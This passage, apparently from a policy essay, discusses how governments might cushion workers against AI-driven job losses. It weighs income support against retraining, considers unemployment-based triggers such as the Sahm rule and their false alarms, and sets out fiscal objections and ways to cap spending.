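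The economist Ioana Marinescu proposes combining two of these ideas, insurance for workers displaced by AI and a small cash payment to everyone that the government could raise if jobs became scarce across the economy (Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*). Increasing a payment that people already receive is easier than starting one that has only been planned, but the government would have to fund the existing payment even if the job losses never came.

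**Retraining** is the measure that governments mention most and the hardest to prepare in advance, because passing a law does not secure the teachers it would need. The evidence for it is also weak. Julian Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* reviews eighty years of American public programs and finds little sign that they worked. Jacobs cites a randomized trial of more than 20,000 people from 1987 to 1992, which he says found no significant gain in employment or earnings. But Howard Bloom and the other economists who analyzed that trial reported in 1997 that it produced modest earnings gains for adults and none for young people. A ten-year evaluation published in 2019 found that one-on-one career counseling helped, but the training did not.

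Some programs have done better. Dynan and colleagues describe courses that screen applicants, teach skills for industries that are hiring locally and help with problems outside the classroom. The courses raised earnings substantially, and the gains lasted. But they depend on employers having vacancies, the condition most likely to fail in a severe shock. A plan could reasonably rely first on income support and keep a few successful courses running so that colleges could expand them.

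### Objections

A trigger can give a false alarm. The Sahm rule, a widely watched recession signal, is met when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The United States reached that threshold in July 2024, and no recession followed. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the trigger starts. In Britain, half a point is 180,000 people. Paying each of them the extra £500 a month for six months would cost £540 million, all of which would go to people who had lost their jobs. A false alarm that launched new training centers would waste much more.

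Governments can also act too late. Dynan and colleagues note that much of the American debate about competition from Chinese imports came only after the damage to workers and towns had become entrenched. They suggest starting some programs on a small scale now, or writing into law the conditions that would trigger them.

A plan could also prepare for the wrong shock, as Britain did when it planned for flu. In *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* (The Argument), Martha Gimbel imagines a government subsidizing radiologists who turn out not to need it. She would rather improve tools that work for any shock. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, RAND researcher Carter Price (2026) worries that planning itself could do harm, because governments or employers who assume that permanent automation is near may stop training people, which could leave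 a country short of workers for essential jobs.

These are good arguments against a plan that lists occupations expected to disappear, but they are much weaker against one that pays people according to what has already happened to them.

The objection from finance ministries is harder to answer, because a promise made in 2027 could fall due under another government in 2031. In Britain a later parliament can repeal almost any law, so the promise would be less binding than Germany's contracts with its coal companies. But cutting payments that people already receive is unpopular, which is partly why a treasury resists making the promise.

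Growth might pay for part of the plan. In the harshest of their four scenarios, Dynan and colleagues estimate that after thirty years American federal debt would be lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be, because faster growth more than makes up for the lost jobs. They warn that some of this improvement could be illusory, since the estimate depends on spending on many programs continuing to shrink relative to the economy. It also depends on AI greatly raising productivity, which Acemoglu doubts.

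A government could limit the commitment by capping total spending, paying the extra benefit for a fixed number of months per person, and requiring each new parliament to renew the law while the trigger is off. The law should not expire once payments have begun, or they could stop in the middle of a crisis, as the American $600 unemployment supplement did.
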